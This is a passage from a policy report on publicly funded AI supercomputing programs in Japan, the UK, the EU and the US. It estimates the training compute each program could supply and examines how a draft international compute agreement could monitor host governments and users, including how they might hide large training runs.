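A company that wants to keep its model secret can pay ABCI's standard rate. It then has no general duty to publish, but if it presents its results, Article 21 of the user agreement requires advance notice. According to ABCI, the notice includes the title, authors, summary, venue and date.

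All four programs give companies building products some way to disclose less than academic researchers do. These companies would matter more to a compute agreement than most academic projects, because they are more likely to train large general-purpose models.

### One entry in a public list

RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates the Fugaku supercomputer, publishes the computing time that each project received and the time it used. Fugaku is outside the four programs and has no GPUs, but its list is a good example of what a program can make public. One entry in RIKEN's *利用研究課題一覧（2020年度実施課題）*, the project list for fiscal year 2020, contains the following:

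| Item | Entry for project hp200161 |
|---|---|
| Project leader | Rio Yokota, Tokyo Institute of Technology |
| Subject | Memory-saving computation of information matrices in deep learning |
| Field | Information and computational science |
| Allocation | 200,000 node-hours |
| Actual use | 56,677 node-hours |

An outsider can learn from this whom to contact and whose papers to read. The subject might also interest a treaty inspector. An information matrix describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in its parameters, and some training methods use one to train models in fewer steps. Article VIII of the draft agreement could restrict research on such a method if it greatly reduced the computing needed for general-purpose AI.

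The hours also put an upper limit on the size of any training run. A Fugaku node can perform about 13.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a single job using all 56,677 node-hours at full speed would have performed 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the draft's Monitored Threshold.

The entry does not include the number of parameters, the FLOP used for training, the data or the code. Nor does it show whether the work matched the plan. The team used 28 percent of its allocation, perhaps because the method needed less computing than expected, or because the team ran out of time or changed its experiments. Another project on the list, in particle physics, used 1,092,172 node-hours against an allocation of 700,000. A foreign government could at least ask why, which it could not do if the list gave only the allocations.

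Announcements about company awards can be less precise. According to LUMI, four startups that won a European AI competition in 2024 were to share 8 million computing hours on LUMI and Leonardo. If a company received an equal share of 2 million hours, and those were GPU-hours on Leonardo, it could reach about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft's Strict Threshold. A company with 2.3 million hours could exceed it, so an inspector would need to know exactly how many hours each company received and on which machine.

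### How the draft agreement's reports differ

Under the draft agreement, advance reports on mid-sized training runs would include the training code, the data and a FLOP estimate. The public programs' reporting and publication duties differ from this in timing, content and audience.

**Timing.** A team with 256 H100s could reach the Monitored Threshold in about 27 hours, but a NAIRR team's first update is due after a month. A European company with a year-long award may not have to file its final report until 15 months after the award starts. A discounted ABCI project that began in April 2025 had until the end of April 2026 to report its results. Before any of these reports was due, a team could have finished a prohibited model and copied it to another country, so the report could help a treaty body punish the violation but not prevent it.

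The UK has recently offered large awards with only light supervision during the project. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside 6 million GPU-hours for a group of research fellows over three years, or 500,000 each. On Isambard-AI, one fellow's share could support about 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The draft agreement would require advance approval for a single run of that size. Under the UK program, officials monitor how much of their allocation fellows use, and fellows can review their research plans and change their requests once a year.

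The programs mainly ask projects to report what they achieved. A NAIRR team could truthfully report that it had trained several models and improved their accuracy, without giving the size of any of them. A published paper may be more useful to an inspector than the official report, because machine-learning papers often give the number of parameters and training tokens, which are enough to estimate the FLOP used in training. But researchers choose which runs to write about, and a team that had trained a prohibited model would leave it out.

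The terms for Isambard-AI come closer to the draft's requirements. The University of Bristol can ask users for information about the software and data they bring, and about their results, to check that they are following the terms. However, users do not have to send their code and data before every large run.

**Audience.** Program reports go to the operator or funding agency, and the public sees a shorter version or only a project summary. Chinese and American officials can read the NAIRR's project list equally easily, so the public lists partly perform the treaty's fifth function, reporting to outsiders. More detailed information stays within the host country. The University of Bristol may share project details with UKRI, or when a British government or judicial authority requires it, but its terms do not mention foreign inspectors. The UK would probably need a new law or new terms before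 it could routinely share these details with foreign inspectors.

The draft would let American and Chinese inspectors see a company's code but would not require the company to make it public, so competitors would not see it. Some companies might prefer this to the NAIRR's openness rule, but others would worry more about foreign inspectors than about competitors.

### Whether users comply

Programs advertise how many projects they support, but there is little public evidence on how many of those projects file their reports or publish their results. EuroHPC JU has the clearest sanction, under which a missing final report "may disqualify future proposal submissions" by any member of the research group. This gives a university group that relies on supercomputers a strong reason to file, but matters much less to a startup that has finished its model and does not plan to apply again.

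Under the NAIRR's later call, teams may lose part of their allocation if they use it too slowly, but the call mentions no penalty for a missing report. UKRI may likewise give its fellows' compute time to others if they leave it unused for long periods. These rules make sense when chips are scarce, but a team training a prohibited model would keep its chips busy and could avoid both penalties.

ABCI lists work that its users have published, including PLaMo-13B, a language model for Japanese and English that the company Preferred Networks released in 2023, and a 2025 model for satellite radar images of Japan. ABCI asks users to send in this information, so the list shows that some users publish, but not what share of them do.

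Acknowledgements could help outsiders measure compliance. The University of Bristol's *Acknowledgements* gives Isambard-AI users a standard sentence to include in their papers, with the code ST/AIRR/I-A-I/1023. Anyone can search for that code to find work done on the machine, but every project uses the same code, so it doesn't show which award a paper came from. If UKRI added a project number to the sentence and published a list of awards, outsiders could see which projects had produced no papers. Programs could also publish their reporting rates with little effort, since they know which awards have ended and which reports have arrived.

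### The case for and against publication

Inspectors could learn a model's size and abilities if the developer publishes it. Preferred Networks, for example, released PLaMo-13B under an open-source license that allows research and commercial use, so anyone can download it, count its parameters and test it. A model with 13 billion parameters passes the Monitored Threshold after about 130 billion tokens of training text, so an inspector could ask how much text the developer used. Other scientists can also check the developer's claims and may find dangerous abilities that the developer missed.

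Publication is less useful against a team that plans to deceive. The hypothetical team that pretended to train a protein model could train a genuine one with about 370 of its 74,000 GPU-hours, publish it and use the remaining hours for its chatbot. The published model would satisfy an openness rule. An inspector would also need the operator's logs to find the chatbot.

The main argument against compulsory publication is that nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. A team elsewhere could train it further on its own chips, benefiting from all the computation that the public program had paid for. Programs that require teams to release new models increase the number of models that others can build on.

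Published training methods can be more troublesome because they help people who never had access to the original machine. The NAIRR requires teams to publish their results, and its focus areas include open-source AI methods. If one of its teams found a much cheaper way to train language models, the draft agreement could forbid publishing it. The phrase "to the extent possible" in the NAIRR's later call might let the team withhold its code, but the rule that all results must be open has no such exception.

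A ban on publishing would have drawbacks too. The NAIRR's first call favoured AI safety research, and developers can use findings from that research only if researchers share them. A host state could also more easily hide a large training run among many unpublished projects. Academics would have less reason to use the public machines if they could not publish.

A program could publish some information about each project and give the rest only to inspectors. The public list would include the project leader, the subject, the hours used, the number of parameters, the total FLOP and any existing model the team started from. Inspectors would also receive the code, the data and the model. Scientists outside the project could not reproduce the work, but they would know that it existed and roughly how large it was.

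Someone would still have to decide which results were safe to publish. Under ABCI's Article 21, the operator already receives a title and summary before a conference talk or press release. A treaty could turn that notice into a review for research on general training methods, with a deadline so that officials could not delay a paper indefinitely. The review would have to happen before researchers posted a draft online, which in machine learning is often months before the conference.

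## Host-state control and capacity reserved for government

Users of a public computing system must apply for access, stay within usage limits and file final reports, but these rules do not bind the government that pays for the system. Programs vet users to protect the host state, so this vetting would not protect other states from the host, as a compute agreement would have to do.

### Why vetting users does not restrain the host

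The difficulty follows from four premises:

1. Governments are among the likeliest violators, as Scher and Thiergart assume, and they may have a military motive.
2. The host writes the access rules. A ministry, or an agency that it funds, can change them or grant an exception without asking any other state.
3. The host does not have to apply. It can use time that it has reserved for itself, or take time from other users.
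4. The host controls the evidence. The operator keeps its logs under the host's law, and the government can classify them.

If all four are true, better vetting would not solve the problem, because the machine could still be used to train a prohibited model even if every outside user were honest. Other states would need limits that the host cannot lift alone and evidence that the host cannot edit.

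Most people would agree that governments might cheat and that they write their own rules. It is less obvious that a host could misuse a shared research machine without outsiders finding out, since hundreds of scientists use these machines and universities often run them. Whether it could depends largely on how much of the machine's computing time it already controls.

### Time that bypasses the open calls

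EuroHPC JU manages between 35 and 50 percent of the time on its supercomputers. Its founding law, *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), sets the limits. The EU's share of the time matches its share of the cost, up to 50 percent on the largest machines and 35 percent on mid-range ones. The host country gets the rest, or divides it with any other countries that helped pay for the machine.

EuroHPC JU limits the tracks for AI companies and AI scientists to 30 and 25 percent of the EU's share of computing time. So on one of the largest machines, the two tracks together can use at most 27.5 percent of the total time.

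Some national centers hold open competitions for their own computing time, as IT4Innovations does in the Czech Republic, but the regulation makes peer review a guiding principle only for the EU's share. EuroHPC JU can allocate some of that share outside its calls. Its board can set separate rules for projects it considers strategic, such as Destination Earth, which models the planet's climate and environment. The EU can also request temporary or permanent direct access for emergencies or for its own security and defence, and EuroHPC JU's executive director must grant it.

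In the UK, the *AI open access call* offered 8 million GPU-hours, about 17 percent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. UKRI's other routes use more. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) also guarantees capacity to two government bodies, Sovereign AI and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangers. Each decides how to use its capacity, and the roadmap does not state the size of either share.

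The AI Security Institute's planned uses include evaluating models and attacking them to find weaknesses. It also gives computing time to others. In the acknowledgements of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group, thanks the institute for access to Isambard-AI and calls the support essential to the work. This arrangement is hard to find on official pages. BriCS lists UKRI and the ministry, Sovereign AI, and a small University of Bristol scheme as the three routes to Isambard-AI, but does not list the institute.

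Sovereign AI's awards also appear in papers. *Design Space of Self-Consistent Electrostatic Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which covers models of the forces between atoms, acknowledges Sovereign AI for computing time on Isambard-AI. The researchers also used three other supercomputers, one of them in France. The acknowledgements don't include the number of GPU-hours, so they don't show how much time the government awarded.

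In Britain, UKRI and the ministry also reserve the right to pause a project in the open access call to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling. The call does not define an urgent requirement or set a maximum length for a pause.

Governments have good reasons for such clauses. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used supercomputers to look for treatments and predict the spread of the virus, and no government would want to wait for the next call for proposals in another outbreak. But the same clauses would also let a government displace other users to train an AI model.

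### The Genesis Mission

The United States has put much of its public computing for AI under direct government control. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science and security as part of the Genesis Mission. According to the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the platform will include the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories and must be able to support "large-scale model training". The laboratories also lend machines to the NAIRR, an open research program.

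The Energy Secretary sets priorities for the mission, under the general leadership of the President's science adviser. The Secretary must also apply "the highest standards of vetting" to users and follow the rules on classified information. These duties protect the platform from outsiders, but the order sets no comparable limit on what the government itself may train.

Engadget's *Trump's Genesis Mission aims to build a centralized AI platform* reports that the platform will probably be linked to two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy has said the supercomputers' uses will include national security, energy and medicine.

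*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission has grown quickly. By July 2026 the department had announced the first 278 projects, and federal commitments exceeded $5 billion. The mission's consortium had more than 340 members, including 142 universities, 157 companies and the laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

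The public can see which projects received funding. The Energy Secretary gives the President more detailed information in a yearly report on the platform's capabilities, users and results. The order does not require a public version of the report, or any figures on the size of training runs.

### Rules on security and defence work

A rule limiting public machines to civilian work would help a treaty body, because any military project would then be a visible breach. EuroHPC JU once had a similar rule. In 2021, Article 16 of its regulation required use of the machines to "focus on civilian applications". The regulation's preamble counted some dual-use cybersecurity work as civilian.

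The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) replaced Article 16, and the current text does not contain that phrase. It also added "security-use needs" to the list of needs that EuroHPC JU's technology should serve. The machines are still primarily for publicly funded research, innovation by smaller companies and applications in the public sector, which includes defence ministries.

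The practical change may be small, because the "focus" on civilian work never banned military work and the EU could already claim direct access for defence. But a foreign government that discovers an army's language model on a European machine can no longer cite Article 16 in its complaint.

The British program has openly invited defence work. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) offered university and public-sector researchers time on Isambard-AI in four priority areas, including "AI for defence and national security". The University of Bristol says that the startups backed by Sovereign AI work in fields that will be critical to the UK's national security. In the United States, Burt lists faster design of weapons systems among the Genesis Mission's official challenges.

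| Type of access | Who decides | What outsiders can see | Security or defence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC national shares | The host country or group of countries | Varies by country; a yearly audit goes to EuroHPC JU's board | No ban in the current regulation |
| EU direct access | The EU; EuroHPC JU's director must agree | Depends on conditions set by the board | Yes, explicitly |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Acknowledgements in some papers | Yes, research on AI security |
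| UK Sovereign AI | Sovereign AI | Announcements and some papers | Yes, including defence |
| UK pauses | UKRI and the ministry | Affected users receive notice | Yes, in "security scenarios" |
| Genesis Mission | The Energy Secretary | List of funded projects | Yes, including weapons design |

An inspector could not treat defence work on any of these machines as a sign of cheating. The host would also have a lawful reason to keep such work secret.

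### A fifth of a machine for a year

Suppose a government reserves 20 percent of a machine with 5,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The 1,000 reserved chips would provide 8.76 million GPU-hours if they ran continuously for a year. That is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the rate used earlier for 16-bit training, 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

In a year, the reserved chips could do twelve times as much computation as the Strict Threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and slightly more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would provide about three times the GPU-hours DeepSeek used to train V3. The chips would pass the draft's Monitored Threshold in about seven hours and its Strict Threshold in about a month, leaving the government eleven months for experiments or for training a better model.

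The government could finish a training run much sooner by pausing everyone else's jobs. With all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take less than six days. If ministers believed the country needed the model urgently, they could truthfully describe the pause as an urgent national requirement.

The national shares of the largest European machines are even bigger. JUPITER has more than 20,000 such chips, so a host with half of the machine's time could reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months.

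These figures are upper limits, and a government might use none of its reserve for a large training run. The AI Security Institute, for example, could use millions of GPU-hours to test other developers' models. Outsiders would need its records to confirm this, because a published total doesn't separate GPU-hours used for testing from those used for training.

### Whether anyone would notice

Defenders of shared machines can reply that such a run would be hard to hide. Regular users would notice if a fifth of the machine became unavailable, because their jobs would wait longer, and many centers let users see which servers are reserved. Staff would learn more about the run than users would, because a run on 1,000 chips would probably fail several times in a month and engineers would have to restart it. Geodesic Research also thanked Isambard-AI's staff for help with troubleshooting, which suggests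 that the staff get involved in the details of work sponsored by the AI Security Institute.

The supplier's engineers might notice too, since anyone who repairs the hardware can tell whether it has been used heavily. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, the university delivered the machine in partnership with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company.

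But most of these people would see only that a large job was running. Most users log in remotely and can read only their own files. If the government said it was testing models or doing defence research, they would have no reason to suspect a violation, because the program allows both. The government could also bring in its own engineers or put university staff under official secrecy law. A researcher might still talk to a journalist, but perhaps only after the run had finished.

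A rival state would also want witnesses it had some reason to trust. The British open access call was for researchers based in the UK, and the Genesis Mission's users must pass American vetting. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's engineers in Bristol might give Washington, but not Beijing, a source of information. The company is also building the two Oak Ridge machines, where its engineers would be subject to the same government as the operator.

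The reply is stronger as an argument about where a government would choose to cheat. A state with military data centers would have little reason to train a secret model on a machine that many academics use. This is more convincing for the United States than for the UK, where Isambard-AI is the most powerful supercomputer. But the UK government expects private companies to own most of the country's computing, so it may also have other options. A treaty body could reasonably worry less about a shared machine than about a military one if the government had not reserved a large part of the shared machine.

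### What joint ownership adds

EuroHPC JU and its member countries have legal rights over the machines, which puts them in a better position than users or suppliers. EuroHPC JU owns the largest machines outright and shares ownership of the mid-range ones with the host side. Each operator signs a hosting agreement under EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes. The operator must arrange a certified audit of its costs and its users' machine time, and send the audit report and usage data to EuroHPC JU's board by January 31 each year. European Commission staff and the EU's auditors can enter EuroHPC JU's own premises to check its spending.

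If a host country with half the time on a jointly owned machine wanted another tenth for a secret training run, it would have to take that time from the EU. The audit should then show that the EU had received too little, and EuroHPC JU could take the operator to court. A purely national facility has no foreign partner with a contract to enforce. Its own country's auditors, legislators and judges might object, but another state could not make them act.

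But if the country stayed within its own half, its partners would lose nothing. The required audit covers costs and hours, not what the chips trained. A training run in February might not appear in the audited figures until the following January, and then only within the country's total hours. Joint ownership therefore protects each partner's share of the machine much better than it protects the rest of the world from a dangerous model.

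The partners are also allies. They may all want a strong European language model, and together they can use the direct-access rule for security and defence. An audit that one EU body sends to another would do little to reassure a Chinese or American official. Joint ownership also may not last for the machine's whole life, since EuroHPC JU can transfer its largest machines to their operators five years after they pass their acceptance tests.

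The 2026 amendment creates AI gigafactories, very large training facilities that private companies and governments will jointly fund. Each must have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the countries that fund the facility. The companies need this body's approval before they significantly change the facility's "strategic purpose" or admit certain foreign users. A treaty could require similar approval before a host moved a research machine to military work. But the amendment narrows the yearly audit, which at gigafactories has to cover only the EU's share of computing time.

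### Binding the host

None of the programs performs the sixth function, binding the host state to other governments. EuroHPC JU comes closest, because a host that took its partners' computing time would face a court it does not control. The preamble to the 2021 regulation also states that use of the machines should respect the EU's international agreements. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it does not create duties by itself, so the EU would have to move that principle into the regulation's articles if it joined a compute agreement.

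An agreement could give outside inspectors stronger versions of the rights that EuroHPC JU already has. Inspectors would receive usage records as soon as the operator created them, instead of once a year, and the records would cover the national share as well as the EU's. They would also need to see what each large job was training. American laboratories would find this hardest to accept, because some of the Genesis Mission's work is likely to be classified.

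Governments could keep their reserved time if they accepted that it would not qualify for lighter oversight. Inspectors would monitor the chips used during that time as closely as those in a military computer, even if the rest of the machine qualified for the permitted-use tier. Before pausing other projects, the host would have to tell the treaty body the size and purpose of the job that would replace them. In a real epidemic, an official could send that notice in a few minutes. A government that wanted to train a secret model would have to send a false notice or none, and inspectors could then compare what the chips were doing with what the government had reported.

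## The move of public compute toward frontier training

The EU, the UK and Japan now openly offer public computing for training large general-purpose models, so a government that wants one no longer has to train it quietly in reserved time. The EU also plans sites several times larger than any public machine it has today.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

The legal basis for AI gigafactories is Regulation 2026/150, which the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026. It defines a gigafactory as a facility that can handle the "complete lifecycle" of very large AI models, from development to large-scale use. According to its preamble, the best AI Factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as those facilities have.

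EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a briefing for bidders, gives the planned sizes of the gigafactories. Four medium-sized sites would each start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, and three large sites would each start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. At full size, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the number of GPUs in the current EuroHPC network. The briefing was not binding, but its figures are consistent with EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), which requires at least three to four times as many chips as the most powerful AI Factories have.

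Governments would mainly be customers of these sites. The EU can pay up to 17 percent of a site's computing equipment costs, and participating countries must at least match that. The companies that build the site pay the remaining costs, including running costs. The regulation lets the EU either help pay for the equipment or buy computing time in advance. EuroHPC JU chose to buy time, according to an opinion article from the European think tank Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Operators can therefore borrow against a guaranteed income, and governments pay only once the machines are running.

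The Commission estimates that each site will cost at least €4 to 5 billion. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase and hopes to add €4 billion from its budget for the years after 2027. National contributions would bring the public total to about €10 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, reports that the Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors.

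The call opened on July 30, 2026, with a deadline of November 12. In October the deadline moved to December 3 because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On November 5, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to February 4, 2027, to let countries finish their budget procedures, but kept the December date for large ones. The lack of early bids may not mean much, since companies often submit complicated bids just before the deadline.

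No consortium has won a site yet. Known contenders include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits in Germany, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. Portugal is backing a bid at the port of Sines with up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC JU would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). EuroHPC JU planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). On that schedule, the first gigafactories would open no later than the second half of 2028 and reach full size perhaps a year later.

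### Who would use the gigafactories

Public funders would get computing time in proportion to their share of the equipment's cost, up to about a third of each site's capacity. Each country would decide how to use its own part, according to EuroHPC JU's answers to questions about the call. The EU's part would be free for public bodies, for companies doing EU-funded research, and for small and fast-growing companies working on their own innovations. The EU could also give free time to developers of open frontier models who win an EU-wide competition.

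The operator could sell the other two-thirds to customers around the world, but users would have to come from the EU or countries the EU considers like-minded, which include all OECD members. EuroHPC JU would have to approve access for users from high-risk countries in advance. The operator could also sign up large foreign cloud companies as "anchor customers", whose regular payments would make the site easier to finance. Open Future points out that, under the tender documents, these customers may keep control of their capacity, and that the site's sovereignty conditions may not apply to their services.

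Some of the contract conditions would suit a compute agreement. An operator may use the chips only for its own gigafactory and may not transfer them without EuroHPC JU's consent. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule, but there the Technical Body gives consent. If the chips come from the United States, the operator must also comply with American restrictions on their use, so a foreign government already has some influence over what happens at the site.

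However, the selection process gives bidders a better score for offering more chips, and none of the criteria in the briefing explicitly covers the dangers of the models that customers might train.

### Frontier training on existing machines

Public programs are already moving toward frontier training, ahead of the gigafactories. Japan's ABCI announced a Frontier AI Development Support Program for fiscal 2026. It supports models with "advanced reasoning capabilities and general-purpose functionality", and ABCI says it is not for experiments or short-term use. A customer must reserve at least 32 servers every day for at least 90 days. In return, ABCI cuts the price by 15 percent, from 270 to 229.5 points per server per day, which saves about 117,000 points on the smallest reservation.

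ABCI's notice sets no upper limit on a reservation. A customer who reserved 200 servers for 90 days would have about 3.5 million GPU-hours, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Because customers must meet the openness conditions for ABCI's development acceleration rate, a foreign government could find out who was using the program, though probably not how large their models were.

The UK selects companies for their importance to the country. Sovereign AI offers each startup up to 1 million GPU-hours through a program worth about £20 million a year at its launch, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. In June 2026, Sovereign AI doubled the computing available to startups after receiving applications for projects that included frontier models. The UK government named Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey as recipients and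 said it was discussing access with about 30 other firms.

At least two of these companies are doing work that a compute agreement might restrict. Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* reports that Cosine is using Isambard-AI to train a large language model that can act as an agent and handle several kinds of data. Cursive is developing "self-improving AI systems" that would keep learning from real-world data and work on their own for long periods. If Cursive's new designs made general-purpose models much more capable, Article VIII of the draft agreement could apply to them at any size.

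EuroHPC JU and the European Commission chose a single large project for their Frontier AI Grand Challenge, launched in February 2026. The winner had to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters and would receive up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), from Cineca, the Italian center that runs Leonardo, lists the other conditions. A private company based in the EU and under EU control had to lead the project, and applicants needed to have developed models with more than 100 billion parameters. The winner must publish the model's parameters and architecture and comply with the AI Act.

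This ownership test is stricter than the rules for ordinary AI Factories awards, which depend on location. It would give a treaty body better information about who controls the developer, although the organizers adopted it to keep the project European.

In June, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA will build an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages and is supposed to perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

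EUROPA could meet the parameter requirement with very different amounts of computing. The organizers encouraged "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. If a model of 400 billion parameters used 40 billion of them per token, training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that used all 400 billion for every token would take ten times as much, more than the roughly 10^25 FLOP that the award can probably support. Even the mixture-of-experts model would exceed the Strict Threshold.

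Two less prominent European awards are of similar size. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open European language models, received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers through EuroHPC JU's "strategic access". That would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP if all the chips were as fast as an H100, and about a third of that if they were all as slow as Leonardo's older ones. Germany's research ministry opened a competition for generative AI models, offering up to 15 million GPU-hours on JUPITER over six months, according to FAU's *Gauss AI Compute Competition opened* (2025). Those hours could have provided about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, presumably divided among several projects.

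### How long 10^26 FLOP would take

At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP an hour. They would need about 714 hours, or 30 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. The table gives the time for each planned size, assuming one training run uses the whole site.

| Site | Minimum H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
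|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first phase | 25,000 | 29 hours | 12 days | 119 days |
| Large, first phase | 40,000 | 18 hours | 7 days | 74 days |
| Medium, full size | 75,000 | 10 hours | 4 days | 40 days |
| Large, full size | 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 30 days |

A real run might take longer because keeping so many chips working together is difficult. At the 30 percent utilization that DeepSeek achieved, the largest site would need 40 days. If developers used 8-bit numbers without losing utilization, the site would need only 15 days. The public third of the site alone could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

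A site with 100,000 chips would have enough computing power to train a model comparable to most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models every month, if its users' methods were as good as Anthropic's.

Even the smallest gigafactory would be well over the limit on cluster speed in *A Narrow Path*, and so would be illegal. A site with exactly 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall just below Aguirre's higher limit but would need a license.

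### The case for and against

Supporters of the programs want to depend less on foreign suppliers. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 European AI companies, backs the gigafactories for this reason in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). A country without its own models could lose access to foreign ones in a political dispute, or have to accept whatever terms their developers set.

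Another argument is that public compute could let more people build large models. Cosine's chief executive told Nvidia that access to Isambard-AI "enables the project, full stop", because the company already had the staff and data but had never had so much compute. Without public machines, the few companies that can afford enough chips would decide which large models exist.

Publicly funded projects may also be easier for a treaty body to find than private ones, which a company can keep secret. The Commission announced EUROPA's developer, minimum size and computing award, and anyone will be able to test the finished model.

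Critics doubt that the gigafactories will bring much independence. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that the chips will still be American and that governments have committed only about €1 billion. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation center. Open Future adds that the customers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include the American cloud companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also questions whether European companies and researchers will need computing on this scale. Even Domyn, which leads EUROPA, is building its own supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026).

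The argument from access seems stronger than the argument from independence, since public awards let some companies train models they could not train otherwise. This access is also the main drawback for a compute agreement, because more teams would learn to train frontier models, and others could build on open models like EUROPA's.

The programs also give governments a reason to oppose strict limits. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would make the EU's chosen frontier model illegal and prevent seven very large sites from doing much of the training they were built for. The sites could still run finished models, so the money would not be wasted, but the EU would probably push for a threshold closer to 10^27 FLOP. It would also have to consider its planned framework agreements with operators, which last six and a half years.

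### Classifying facilities or workloads

If public machines were used only for science, a treaty could list them as research facilities and inspect them lightly. This would be convenient because buildings don't move, and inspectors could confirm the owner and the number of chips in a few visits. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose excluding some sites from monitoring, but based on the sites' hardware rather than their purpose.

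The frontier programs make such a list unsafe. Isambard-AI serves both fusion researchers and Cosine, and ABCI gives a discount for training general-purpose models. An inspector who knows that a machine is public and for research knows who paid for it and something about its users, but neither fact limits the size or abilities of the models trained on it. A gigafactory would be even harder to classify, because one building would serve universities, startups, governments and foreign cloud companies.

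A treaty could instead classify workloads and decide whether to permit each job based on its computation, starting model and purpose. The IceNet team could forecast sea ice anywhere, including at a gigafactory, while EUROPA would need special approval even on a university's machine. Private companies could qualify on the same terms, which would also help the many academics who do not use the national facilities.

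Inspectors would need very complete records to rule out a run at the Strict Threshold. A full-size gigafactory could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and the run would take less than 0.1 percent of that. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the chip-hours, and a run that small could easily be hidden among ordinary failures and idle time. On Isambard-AI, the same run would take about 1.5 percent of the year's capacity, so accounting for 98.5 percent of the chip-hours would be enough.

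Some of the records might not exist, because gigafactories will offer "bare metal" access, in which a customer rents whole servers and installs its own software. The operator would know how many servers the customer had rented but might not know what jobs ran on them. An anchor customer that controlled its own part of the site could disclose even less. Contracts would have to require these customers to give inspectors their job records. The EU would have to add that condition before signing the contracts or renegotiate them later.

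Inspectors would have less to check if the permitted class covered only a partition, meaning a fixed part of the machine. Suppose an operator set aside 512 chips for permitted work, with no fast connection to the rest. Together, the 512 chips would need about 14 hours to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and 58 days to reach the Strict Threshold. Limiting each project to two weeks on the partition would cap its training there at about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors could check that time limit without reading anyone's code.

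The separation would have to be physical. Many supercomputers already divide their chips into partitions, but only in software, so an administrator can move chips between them in minutes. Inspectors could remove the network cables between the two parts and seal the connectors. They would also need a record of each saved model that left the partition, in case a team continued training it elsewhere.

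Permanent partitions would slow or prevent some climate simulations, which need most of a large machine at once. An operator could ask for approval to run such a simulation as a single workload, and inspectors could check that the chips were mainly doing 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers rarely use for training.

A sensible arrangement would therefore combine the two, letting small projects run in a sealed partition with little paperwork and requiring workload approval for anything larger. On a machine like Isambard-AI, the partition might hold a large share of the chips. At a gigafactory it would be a tiny part of the site, and inspectors would treat the other 99,000 or so chips as a frontier facility even when a university was using them.

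## Registering research facilities under an agreement

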